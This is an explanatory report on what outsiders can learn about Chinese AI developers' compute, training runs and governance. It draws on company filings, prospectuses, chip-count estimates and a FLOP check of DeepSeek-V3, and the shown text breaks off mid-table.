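# Chinese AI companies between private firm and state programme: what outsiders can observe

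## What outsiders can see of a company and of a state programme

Several Chinese organisations, of which DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are the best known, develop large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Their best releases come close to those of the leading American laboratories. Like companies elsewhere, they raise money from investors, compete for researchers and publish technical papers. They also work under a party-state (the single system of authority formed by the Chinese Communist Party and the government bodies it leads) that can fund them, restrict them and tell them what to do.

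Governments, rival laboratories and researchers would like to know whether a Chinese AI developer is racing, slowing down, or hiding a large effort behind a modest public one. To interpret what they see, they first have to decide whether the developer is a private company or a state programme, meaning an effort whose goals, budget and secrecy a government sets, whoever carries out the work. If a company publishes nothing about its next model for nine months, it may be guarding a trade secret or may have run short of chips, and outsiders can probably tell which from its bills, its customers and the people who quit. The same silence from a state programme is compatible with almost any activity.

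### Five things an observer wants to know

Observability is how much people outside an organisation can find out about what it has, what it does and who directs it. For an AI developer, five questions cover most of it:

1. How large is the compute stock? This means all the AI chips the developer owns or can use, including chips it rents abroad.
2. How large was the largest training run? A training run is the single computation that produces a model, and its size (in chip-hours, or in total arithmetic operations, FLOP) is probably the best single sign of how hard a developer is pushing.
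3. Who sets the goals? It could be a founder, a board, paying customers or a ministry.
4. Who can give orders? A founder may set the goals for years while an official holds an unused power to redirect the staff or the chips.
5. What safety work does the developer do? Here the observer wants to know which dangerous abilities the developer tests for, and whether a bad result has ever held up a release. A developer that waits for safety reasons and one that has run out of chips both release late, and without an answer here they look the same.

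### How a company becomes visible

Companies leave records because shareholders, lenders, tax offices and suppliers need them. Audited accounts are the best of these records, since directors who sign false ones risk lawsuits. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, is a useful example because it went from unlisted to listed within 2026. In June it announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft Form S-1, the registration statement that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reviews before a public share sale. It published the filing on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

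The filing gave outsiders their first detailed look at the company's audited finances. International Business Times' *When Is Anthropic's IPO?* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against $2.33 billion a year earlier, and that one equipment lease commits it to about $125.2 billion in rent over five years. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts its total purchase and lease commitments at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. These figures answer much of the first question, though money is an indirect measure of chips. Estimating the number of chips from spending requires prices and rental terms, and estimating the largest training run also requires the split between training new models and answering customers' requests.

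Anthropic's filing is unusually exact about who can give orders. The seven founders jointly hold one share with 50.1% of the vote, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors, so the public shareholders cannot outvote either. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that the filing also devotes about 94 pages to risk factors, including the risk that the company's models take harmful actions on their own. However, risk factors protect the company against later lawsuits and are weak evidence of how much testing it does.

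OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is still unlisted, though it also submitted a draft S-1 confidentially in June 2026. OpenAI's *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) says the company announced the step because it expected a leak, and that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". As of early December 2026, Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* and Constantin's *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (2026) both put the listing in 2027. Until it lists, OpenAI does not have to file periodic public reports with the SEC. It chooses which revenue and fundraising figures to release and, as Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI* notes, has published nothing equivalent to Anthropic's statements.

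Outsiders still learn a good deal about private companies. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter by capefearadvisors, reports that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained OpenAI's audited results for 2025 and that the Financial Times verified them. It puts OpenAI's costs at $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, the company's largest supplier of compute. When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote to staff in December about putting revenue first, CNBC had the memo within about a day. Information also gets out through investors. Anthropic's backers cut their estimates of its value from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion after it showed some figures at an investor event, and Reuters reported much of the prospectus before its publication, according to *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026).

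Outsiders can also learn about a company from its customers, former staff and lawsuits. Customers notice when a service slows down or rations access, which suggests a shortage of chips. Former staff can describe what management cares about, as far as their contracts allow and they are willing to take the risk. Lawsuits can make internal documents public, as Elon Musk's case against OpenAI did with the founders' early emails about the organisation's purpose. None of these sources reliably reveals the size of a training run, and outsiders can't see most safety work unless the developer writes it up. California has required large developers to publish a safety framework since January 2026, but a framework only describes what the developer intends to do.

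The fair comparison for an unlisted Chinese developer is with an unlisted American one, about which the public knows only what the company chooses to release and what leaks.

### How a state programme becomes visible

Governments publish budgets, but a secret programme seldom has its own line in them. Procurement records are more useful, because an agency that buys from outside suppliers has to describe what it wants, and a tender will often name the buyer, the goods and the winner. Satellite images can reveal large construction projects. In 2021 analysts at the Middlebury Institute in California used commercial images to find about 120 missile silos under construction in the desert near Yumen, in north-western China. A very large data centre is also hard to hide, since it needs a large grid connection and extensive cooling equipment, but outsiders cannot tell from an image whose model is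 being trained there.

Outsiders depend on intelligence services and defectors to learn about goals and orders, and they can rarely check what these sources claim. The Iraqi defector code-named Curveball gave German intelligence an invented account of mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the US government used it in its case for war in 2003. Outsiders can also sometimes draw conclusions from a halt in publication. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. His inference depended on their having published freely before. DeepSeek and its rivals do publish, so outsiders could learn something if their papers suddenly stopped.

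A state's broad goals can be easier to learn than a company's, because governments announce them. In its 2017 AI strategy, the Chinese government called for major breakthroughs in basic AI theory by 2025. CSIS, a Washington think tank, judges in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* that DeepSeek achieved exactly that goal. This match between plan and outcome doesn't show whether anyone in government directed the work, and by CSIS's own account the money and the chips came from a hedge fund. The usual channels reveal little about training runs or safety testing inside a secret programme.

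A missing entry in the accounts is stronger evidence about a company than about a state programme. If a listed company's accounts show no spending on a giant data centre, the company probably doesn't have one. If a state is paying and wants secrecy, the entry would be missing whether or not the data centre exists, so its absence should barely change anyone's estimate. A developer can also operate mostly as a company but do some work for the state, for instance under military-civil fusion (China's policy of making civilian technology and firms serve military needs, and the reverse). Its accounts could then be accurate and still leave out the state work.

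### The firms

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using machine learning. Liang Wenfeng co-founded High-Flyer in 2015 and founded DeepSeek in 2023. By mid-2022 High-Flyer had spent over 1.2 billion yuan (roughly $180 million) on two data centres and bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, then the world's most advanced AI chips. CSIS notes that only four other companies in China, all major technology companies, had as many at the time. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, made it famous and briefly took more than $600 billion off Nvidia's market value in a day. In June 2026 DeepSeek accepted outside money for the first time, from investors that included a state AI fund (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush*).

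**Alibaba**, based in Hangzhou, is a conglomerate built on online shopping and cloud computing, and it makes the Qwen models. Its shares have traded in New York since 2014, and it files annual reports with the SEC, the American securities regulator. Those reports cover the whole group, and Qwen is one of its many activities. Alibaba also owns part of its rival Moonshot, so the two companies are not entirely separate.

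Yang Zhilin founded **Moonshot**, a Beijing start-up, in 2023 after studying AI at Carnegie Mellon University. The company makes the Kimi models. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and open weights, meaning that Moonshot published those parameters for anyone to run and examine. Moonshot's investors include Alibaba, Tencent and, since May 2026, the state-owned telephone operator China Mobile, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). The company filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing in September, according to Osawa's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. It has had to give up its Cayman Islands holding company before listing, because the Chinese government is pressing Chinese firms to drop such structures. wallstreet-online's *50 Milliarden*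 attributes the change to a wish for better transparency and governance.

**Zhipu** (which trades as Z.ai) came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and **MiniMax** is a Shanghai start-up. Both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. They are good comparators for DeepSeek and Moonshot because they do much the same work under the same party-state but have to publish audited accounts. They also answer to outside shareholders. Z.ai's shares rose 2,000% in under six months and then lost more than 85% from their June 2026 peak, according to The Business Times' *China’s next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO*.

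| Developer | Status in December 2026 | Public audited accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Listed in New York and Hong Kong | Yes, for the whole group |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Listed in Hong Kong | Yes |
| MiniMax | Listed in Hong Kong | Yes |
| Moonshot | Unlisted; Hong Kong listing planned for early 2027 | No |
| DeepSeek | Unlisted; Shanghai listing planned for 2027 | No |
| OpenAI | Unlisted; US listing planned for 2027 | No, apart from the leaked 2025 results |
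| Anthropic | Listed in New York since November 2026 | Yes |

Whether a company is in a "yes" row or a "no" row depends on whether it is listed on a stock market, not on its nationality. DeepSeek's lack of published accounts is therefore poor evidence that it is a state programme. Nationality does, however, affect who decides whether a company can list. A mainland company needs approval from China's securities regulator even to list in Hong Kong, and Gordon thinks this may be hard to get for firms in strategic technologies. In November 2026 the Financial Times, citing three unnamed people, reported that the regulator had informally told banks to pause share offerings. If that is right, officials in Beijing can decide when, or whether, DeepSeek or Moonshot publishes a prospectus.

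### Why chips are the quantity most argued over

The size of a training run is roughly the number of chips, times the speed of each, times the share of that speed the developer uses, times the duration. A developer's stock of chips therefore limits what it can train in a given time, how many experiments it can run and how many customers it can serve. Chips can also be counted, because few firms make them, they are expensive, and they pass through contracts and customs. A better algorithm may leave no trace until its inventor publishes it.

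Outsiders can learn only so much about a developer from its chip count, because algorithms matter too. CSIS cites estimates from the research institute Epoch AI that computing resources were growing 4.6-fold a year and algorithms were improving 3-fold. A developer with few chips but good algorithms can keep up for a while. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that efficiency gains do little to reduce demand for chips, because companies spend the savings on training smarter models.

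The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia has never been allowed to sell its H100 there, although for about a year it could sell the H800, a version with slower links between chips. CSIS points out that admitting to training on H100s would mean confessing to a breach of US law, so DeepSeek would have a motive to conceal any it used. Reporting a low chip count also makes a laboratory look more capable. These motives don't show that DeepSeek lied, but outsiders can't determine what chips it used from its own figures alone.

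The dispute over DeepSeek's V3 model, from December 2024, mixes up the first two of the five questions. DeepSeek reported that training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which comes to $5.576 million at $2 an hour. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous sources, claimed that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation: at least 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. The two claims are compatible, though many readers took the second as a refutation of the first. By Nvidia's specifications, an H20 has about 15% of the computing power of an H100, so the 50,000 chips are equivalent to about 24,500 H100s. If DeepSeek could have used them all on one job, they would have finished the V3 run in under five days. Outsiders can therefore infer almost nothing from the run about how many chips there were, or what the chips did for the rest of the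 year.

Decent evidence suggests that DeepSeek's claim to have trained V3 on H800 chips is at least partly true. The analyst Ben Thompson observed that many of V3's design choices make sense only if its engineers were working around slow links between chips, a specific limitation of the H800. CSIS accepts this but adds that the design choices do not rule out DeepSeek having H100s elsewhere.

A similar argument has since arisen about Moonshot, with better documents. In November 2026 Bloomberg, citing papers filed with Beijing regulators, reported that the company had signed contracts in August to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300, a chip that US rules keep out of China. The contracts valued the servers at 432 million yuan, or 13.5 million each, roughly 350% above the American price, according to The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts*. The order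 is small for a developer of Moonshot's size, and the price suggests that such chips are scarce. Demand for Kimi K3 had already strained the company's computing capacity that summer, so it may have wanted the servers to answer customers, to train its next model, or both.

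## Company filings, prospectuses and registry records

Alibaba has the heaviest disclosure duties of the Chinese developers. It publishes audited accounts under both American and Hong Kong rules, and American inspectors can check its auditor's work. Next come Zhipu and MiniMax, which issued prospectuses before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026 and must now give shareholders audited annual accounts and half-year results, which need not be audited. Moonshot has given the Hong Kong exchange a draft prospectus that the public can't read. DeepSeek has to disclose very little to the public. Like any mainland company, it registers its shareholders, capital and legal representative with the market regulator, but it may keep its revenue and assets private.

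This ranking poorly reflects how much outsiders can learn about each firm's AI work. MiniMax does little besides building and selling models, so most of its cloud spending is on AI. Alibaba includes its spending on Qwen in much larger totals, so outsiders can't separate it out.

### Alibaba's annual report

Foreign companies whose shares trade in the United States file an annual report with the SEC on Form 20-F. In its May 2026 report, Alibaba (2026) reported revenue of 1,024 billion yuan ($148 billion) for the year to March. The value of its property, equipment and intangible assets rose 34%, from 224.3 billion to 299.7 billion yuan. Much of the increase is probably data centres, since Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. But the figure also covers warehouses and offices, and the increase understates what the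 company spent because it is net of depreciation.

The accounts are better evidence of how long Alibaba can keep spending. Its operations brought in 76.2 billion yuan of cash, less than half the previous year's 163.5 billion. A costly push into 30-minute deliveries probably explains much of the fall. The group still held 287 billion yuan in cash and short-term investments.

Form 20-F has no item for chips. In their letter to shareholders, Alibaba's chairman and chief executive write that the group's own T-Head AI chips "have achieved production at scale", but they give no number. They also disclose that AI-related products made up 30% of the cloud division's revenue from outside customers in the last quarter. This figure measures what customers buy, so Alibaba could start a very large training run without changing it.

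Alibaba discloses more about its legal structure. China restricts foreign ownership of internet businesses, and Alibaba's parent is a Cayman Islands company, so it controls some of its Chinese businesses, known as variable interest entities (VIEs), by contract instead of owning them. Chinese citizens own each VIE on paper, usually through several layers of companies and partnerships. They pledge their shares to an Alibaba subsidiary and sign over their votes, and the VIE pays most of its profits to the subsidiary as service fees. Alibaba names the four nominal owners of one VIE, Alibaba Cloud Computing Ltd., all of them senior managers or members of the partnership that nominates Alibaba's directors.

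The main VIEs earned only about 12% of the group's revenue from third parties, but their property, equipment and intangible assets more than doubled in the year, from 18.4 billion to 43.9 billion yuan. Servers are the most likely explanation, since the cloud company is a VIE. Alibaba combines the main VIEs' figures, so outsiders can't confirm this. If servers do explain the increase, some of the hardware behind Qwen belongs to a company that Alibaba controls only through contracts under Chinese law. No court has tested these contracts. Alibaba warns that its shares could become worthless if the government decides that the contracts break its rules on foreign investment.

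Alibaba warns that the state has "significant oversight and discretion over the conduct of our business" and may intervene in its operations. Since 2021 the SEC has asked Chinese companies to include such warnings, and many use nearly the same words. The warning is therefore good evidence that the power exists, but it gives almost no indication of how often officials use it. Alibaba also admits that the authorities publish some of their internal rules late or not at all, and that these rules may apply retroactively, so it could break a rule without knowing the rule exists.

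### What MiniMax and Zhipu spend on computing

MiniMax rents its computing power from cloud companies. Its draft prospectus, published before listing, separates the cost of training from the cost of serving customers, so outsiders can compare the two. Cloud services for training cost $47.2 million in 2023, $140.6 million in 2024 and $142.4 million in the first nine months of 2025. These sums include experiments, evaluations and prototypes as well as finished models. Serving customers falls under cost of sales, which was $41.0 million in the same nine months, so MiniMax spent more than three times as much on training as on serving customers.

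A yearly bill can be turned into a rough number of chips:

chips running all year = yearly bill ÷ price per chip-hour ÷ 8,760 hours

At $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for V3, MiniMax's 2024 bill would cover 70.3 million chip-hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so that is equivalent to about 8,000 chips running continuously all year. The price is a guess, and doubling it would halve the number of chips. The first nine months of 2025 have 6,552 hours, so that is the divisor for that period.

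| Assumed price per chip-hour | Chips in 2024 | Chips in January to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 16,100 | 21,700 |
| $2 | 8,000 | 10,900 |
| $3 | 5,400 | 7,200 |
| $4 | 4,000 | 5,400 |

If the true price is between $1 and $4, the estimate for 2024 is uncertain by a factor of four. Long contracts usually bring discounts, and several Chinese cities give start-ups vouchers that pay part of their computing bills. Both would mean more chips than the $2 row shows, while storage and networking charges would mean fewer. The estimate also applies only to the type of chip whose price was used, and an H20 does far less computing per hour than an H100.

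The size of MiniMax's largest training run is even harder to infer from the bill. In 2024 the company could have paid for about 25 runs of V3's size, or for one much larger model and little else. But the bill does rule out a model that needed several hundred million chip-hours that year, unless somebody else supplied the chips.

Comparing a company with its own past is more reliable, because most of the error in the price cancels out. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports research and development (R&D) costs of $296.9 million, up from $124.3 million a year earlier, and attributes the rise mainly to cloud services for training. The payroll gives a rough minimum for spending on those services. MiniMax paid all its employees $68.9 million in the half-year, so even if every one of them worked in research, $228 million of R&D spending would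 remain. In 2025, cloud services made up nearly all non-staff R&D spending. At $2 per chip-hour, $228 million would rent about 26,000 chips for the full six months.

MiniMax doubled its quarterly R&D spending around the time it raised money on the stock market. CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* (2026) gives R&D spending of $253 million for the whole of 2025, which leaves about $73 million for the last quarter. In the first half of 2026, the average was $148 million a quarter. Part of the increase may be higher rents for scarce chips, but it is still fairly strong evidence that MiniMax was speeding up its R&D.

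Zhipu's prospectus, as summarised in GMT8 Press' *Wisdom Map submits application* (2025), shows R&D spending rising from 84.4 million yuan in 2022 to 2.195 billion in 2024. The company lost 4.72 billion yuan in 2025 on revenue of 724 million, mostly because of research costs, according to South China Morning Post's *Zhipu AI revenue jumps 132% in first post-IPO report, missing estimates* (2026). Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports R&D spending of 2.13 billion yuan for the half-year. Subtracting the company's entire payroll from that figure leaves at least 1.65 billion yuan, or about $245 million, in non-payroll R&D spending, close to MiniMax's minimum.

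Zhipu's cost of sales rose from 95.5 million to 702.3 million yuan over the year, mainly because of computing fees. Cost of sales and non-staff R&D spending together came to about 2.35 billion yuan, up from 1.19 billion a year earlier, so the company's computing costs seem to have roughly doubled. In the same announcement, Zhipu states that its revenue from online services per yuan spent on computing rose about 14-fold, while that revenue itself rose about 28-fold, which also implies a doubling. Both estimates rely on Zhipu's unaudited numbers, but they would probably not agree so well if the first were badly wrong.

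Zhipu's capital spending is a misleading guide to whether it had started buying chips. The spending rose more than sevenfold, to 390.6 million yuan, which the company attributes to its purchase of a Beijing firm for up to 360.5 million yuan. That firm owned a lot of property, plant and equipment, an accounting category that includes buildings as well as servers.

Zhipu also gives a chip count, which is rare. It reports running its models for customers on a cluster of "over 100,000 domestic chips". The number comes from the business review, not the accounts, and nobody can convert it into H100-equivalents without knowing the type of chip. It also looks high given Zhipu's costs. Even if the whole cost of sales had gone on 100,000 chips for six months, Zhipu would have paid only about 24 US cents per chip-hour. The chips may be cheap and weak, but more likely the cluster reached this size late,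 since Zhipu describes a model released in August as its first to serve very heavy traffic entirely from domestic chips.

Zhipu has been on the US Entity List (organisations that can receive controlled American technology only under licence) since January 2025, so it has good reason to advertise its use of domestic chips and keep quiet about foreign ones. In its 2025 results, published under the name Knowledge Atlas, it claimed that its models ran about as efficiently on domestic chips as on the best foreign ones. By August 2026, it described the memory capacity and bandwidth of domestic chips as the main technical constraint. Both statements are about running models for customers, and neither identifies the chips used to train them.

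The announcement reveals more about Zhipu's goals. Zhipu tells its shareholders that it wants each generation of its models to be trained in environments built by the previous generation. It calls this "Fully Self Training", though it concedes that many engineers are still involved. It also promises that humans will make the final judgement about risk, and that outside teams will test models before their release as open weights. A company that wants to raise more money has an incentive to sound ambitious, but the announcement still does not suggest that Zhipu is holding back.

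### DeepSeek in other companies' filings

DeepSeek has never announced its first outside fundraising. The best public record of it comes from a luggage maker, Anhui Korrun, whose shares trade in China and which therefore has to report its investments. In July 2026 Korrun disclosed that a fund it had put money into had spent 2.9 billion yuan on an indirect stake of 0.8265% in DeepSeek, according to AsiaOne. Dividing the price by the stake gives the implied value of the whole company:

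2.9 billion ÷ 0.008265 ≈ 351 billion yuan

Korrun's other figures are consistent with this. It had contributed 40 million yuan, or 1.38% of the fund, and 1.38% of 0.8265% is the 0.0114% of DeepSeek that it reported holding. A second listed company, Jiuan Medical, disclosed that it had paid 750 million yuan for about 0.21%. That implies a valuation of about 357 billion yuan, with a range of 349 to 366 billion because the 0.21% is rounded. The filings of two unrelated companies, each with legal duties to its own shareholders, therefore imply almost the same valuation. Reuters had reported in June, before either filing, that DeepSeek would be worth between 350 and 400 billion yuan after the investment.

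AsiaOne notes that the calculation is limited because neither company specified whether the funds bought new or existing shares, or whether the shares carried special rights. A buyer will pay more for a share that comes with a guaranteed way to sell it, for instance, and multiplying that price by all the shares then overstates the company's value. The 351 billion is therefore the value implied by one transaction, not DeepSeek's official valuation. The filings also leave out DeepSeek's revenue, costs and chips. Other records are needed to identify the other investors and the rights they obtained.

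The amount DeepSeek raises is more useful for estimating its compute than its valuation, because it limits what the company can buy beyond what its founder and High-Flyer provide. Reuters put the first round at about 50 billion yuan, and reported in May that DeepSeek wanted the money for computing capacity and better employee benefits. In October DeepSeek completed a second round of $15 billion, nearly twice its initial target, according to the Wall Street Journal report cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026). These totals come from unnamed sources, and outsiders don't know how much of the money DeepSeek will spend on chips.

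### Moonshot's restructuring and the two planned listings

Until 2026 Moonshot had a structure that many Chinese start-ups used to raise foreign capital. Investors bought shares in an offshore company, which either owned the Chinese business directly (a red-chip structure) or controlled it by contract (the VIE version). China's securities regulator has not banned these structures, but it has become reluctant to approve listings that use them. Caixin Global's *China’s Scrutiny of Offshore Listing Structure Clouds AI Firms’ IPO Paths* (2026) reported in April that Moonshot and its rival StepFun were both considering whether to dismantle theirs. According to the AI-generated digest attached to the article, only 28 of the 470 companies that had filed for overseas listings under the current rules used a VIE. MiniMax, a Cayman company, listed in January, shortly before approvals nearly stopped.

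Bloomberg Law's *Moonshot AI to Overhaul Structure to Win Nod for Hong Kong IPO* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reports that Moonshot emailed its shareholders in May that it would start to dismantle the structure. Moonshot had to make the change before it filed confidentially in Hong Kong in September, according to DealStreetAsia's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot files confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. The report adds that investors in the latest funding round valued Moonshot at $50 billion. Regulators made one route to a listing slow and uncertain without forbidding anything or issuing a public order, and Moonshot rearranged its ownership within about five months.

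The change should make Moonshot's ownership easier to trace. Caixin's digest reports that the founder, Yang Zhilin, held almost 79% of the mainland company, while Alibaba, Tencent and others had invested over $2.2 billion in the business offshore. Anyone who checked only the mainland company would have concluded that Yang owned nearly four-fifths of Moonshot. Once the investors hold shares in the mainland company directly, the register should roughly match the real ownership. Chinese regulators gain most, because they can see the whole ownership chain and have authority over the company at the top.

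A prospectus would give outsiders Moonshot's first audited accounts, normally covering three years, and probably a breakdown of research spending like MiniMax's. It should also describe large dealings with major shareholders. Alibaba is a major shareholder in MiniMax, so MiniMax had to disclose that it spent $10.0 million with Alibaba's cloud business in 2024 and $58.3 million in the first nine months of 2025, or roughly a third of its whole cloud bill. If Alibaba's stake in Moonshot is large enough, a prospectus would also show how far Moonshot depends on a competitor for chips. Moonshot's lawyers would have to describe the legal risk of its rented B300 servers, though probably in vague terms.

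Outsiders may not see a company's prospectus until shortly before its shares trade. Hong Kong lets technology companies keep draft prospectuses confidential until the exchange's listing committee has heard the application. Zhipu published its prospectus on 19 December 2025 and listed about three weeks later.

DeepSeek is preparing to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies. In July it aimed to file before the end of 2026, and TechNode reports that by late October it was speeding up preparations for a possible listing in early 2027. A Shanghai prospectus would be in Chinese but could be more detailed than one from Hong Kong, because the Shanghai exchange publishes its questions to the company along with the answers. However, companies can ask permission to withhold state secrets and trade secrets, and some chip designers have used this exemption to replace their customers'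 names with codes.

Moonshot considered selling shares in Shanghai as well as Hong Kong, partly because so many companies were waiting to list in Hong Kong, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (2026). As of early December, both companies still planned to list in 2027, though the reported pause in share offerings could delay either listing.

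### Auditors' papers, data laws and closed databases

The reliability of audited accounts depends on the quality of the audit. For years the Chinese authorities refused to let the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American body that inspects auditors, see the working papers of audit firms in China, arguing that the papers might contain state secrets. Congress responded in December 2020 with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which bars a company's shares from American markets if the PCAOB can't inspect its auditor for two years in a row (originally three). In December 2021 the PCAOB reported that it could not fully inspect any audit firm in mainland China or Hong Kong, and in August 2022 the SEC put Alibaba on its list of affected companies.

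The two sides settled the dispute that same month, when the PCAOB signed a protocol with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. In December 2022 the PCAOB announced that it had obtained complete access. In its first results, published in May 2023, it reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it had checked at KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. A deficiency means that the auditor gathered too little evidence for its opinion; it does not show that the accounts were false. The agreement was still working in May 2026, when Alibaba wrote that it did not expect to return to the SEC's list but warned that future access depends on relations between the two countries.

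The settlement makes Alibaba's accounts more trustworthy but doesn't affect those of the four start-ups, because their shares don't trade in the United States. The inspectors also don't look for chips or secret projects. Since March 2023, Chinese companies that list abroad have needed official approval before giving banks, auditors or foreign regulators any document that contains state secrets or the "working secrets" of a government body. This makes it even easier to leave state work out of otherwise accurate accounts.

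Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. Violators face fines of up to 5 million yuan and can lose their licences. If American investigators wanted DeepSeek's server logs to establish which chips it had used, DeepSeek could not legally hand them over without that approval. The article does not stop a company from publishing its chip count or describing a training run in a paper, so a developer that does not disclose its chips has either chosen not to or is following some other instruction.

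Separate rules require companies to pass a security review before they send "important data" abroad. The government relaxed these rules in March 2024, exempting many routine transfers and telling companies they didn't have to treat data as important unless an authority had labelled it so. Companies can now send ordinary business records abroad more easily, but this doesn't help outsiders if a company doesn't want to share them.

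Reduced access to Chinese corporate databases has probably hurt independent researchers more than any of these laws. Services such as Qichacha and Tianyancha collect registry entries, shareholdings and court cases, and analysts used them to trace ownership through several layers of companies. In 2022 and 2023 these services, along with the financial data provider Wind, cut off many users outside China or limited what they could see. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2023 that the authorities had acted partly because American think tanks had used open Chinese sources to write about the Chinese military's use of AI. A revised counter-espionage law, which took effect that July, covers documents and data "related to national security and interests", a phrase broad enough to worry anyone in China who looks up records for a foreign client.

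The official company register is still free to use in principle, but foreign users often can't load it. It has become somewhat more informative since July 2024, when companies were first required to publish how much of their promised capital shareholders have paid in. Since November 2024 companies have also had to report the people who ultimately own or control them, but only the authorities and certain institutions, such as banks, can see those entries. Reporters can still find valuable documents in Chinese records, as Bloomberg did in November 2026 with Moonshot's server contracts, but researchers abroad who have lost access to those records find it harder to check such reports.

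## What the laboratories publish about their own models

DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen team all publish technical reports on their models, which outsiders can read even without access to company records. No auditor checks these reports, and developers can leave out whatever they like. But engineers elsewhere try to reuse the methods, so they tend to discover false claims about them. False claims about hardware are less likely to be discovered, because engineers can copy an algorithm without knowing how many chips its developer used.

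### Checking DeepSeek's figures for V3

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), now two years old, is probably the fullest account of training hardware from a leading Chinese developer. In it, DeepSeek states that it trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, took 2.664 million chip-hours. Teaching the model to handle long documents took another 119,000, and post-training, which turns the raw model into a usable assistant, took only 5,000. DeepSeek bases its $5.576 million cost figure on the total of 2.788 million chip-hours. It adds that the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs, a caveat many people omitted when they repeated the number.

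Anyone can check whether the pre-training figure is physically plausible. V3 has 671 billion parameters but is a "mixture of experts", which means that it uses only some of them, 37 billion, for each token (a word or piece of a word). Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run needed about

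6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

At 3,600 seconds an hour, 2.664 million chip-hours are 9.59 billion chip-seconds. Dividing the operations by the chip-seconds gives the speed at which each chip must have worked:

3.29 × 10^24 ÷ 9.59 × 10^9 ≈ 343 trillion operations per second

Nvidia's rated speed for this chip is about 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so DeepSeek would have used about 35% of it. Meta reported 38% to 43% for its largest Llama 3 model the same year. V3 did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the rated speed is twice as high, so DeepSeek used only 17% by that standard. Neither percentage is suspiciously high. In a 2025 paper on V3's hardware, DeepSeek's engineers reported about 39% of the 16-bit speed, but they counted some operations that the rule of thumb leaves out. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*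 (2025) uses a slightly different formula and arrives at 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours.

Outsiders can use this check to reject claims that are too small. Even with its chips running at their full 16-bit speed, DeepSeek would have needed about 920,000 chip-hours for the run, so outsiders could have dismissed a claim of 300,000. The check is much less useful for detecting a developer that used more than it admitted. If DeepSeek had used 5 million chip-hours, its chips would have run at about 18% of their rated speed, which is poor but possible. The check also relies on the number of training tokens, which only DeepSeek can count.

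None of this arithmetic involves DeepSeek's compute stock, because it covers only one job that kept 2,048 chips busy for about eight weeks.

### The estimate of 50,000 chips

SemiAnalysis published its estimate of about 50,000 Hopper chips in January 2025, about five weeks after V3's release. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) says that DeepSeek shares the chips with High-Flyer for trading, research, training and serving customers. It gives numbers for the H800s and H100s but mentions only "orders for many more" H20s. heise online's *DeepSeek* puts the number of H20s at 30,000 and adds 10,000 older A100s, bringing the total to 60,000 chips. Some of the H20s may therefore still have been on order when the estimate appeared.

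| Chip | Number | H100-equivalents | Could Nvidia legally sell it to China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | 3,200 | Yes, until autumn 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Yes, until October 2023 |
| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | No |
| H20 | 30,000 | 4,500 | Yes, at the time of the estimate |

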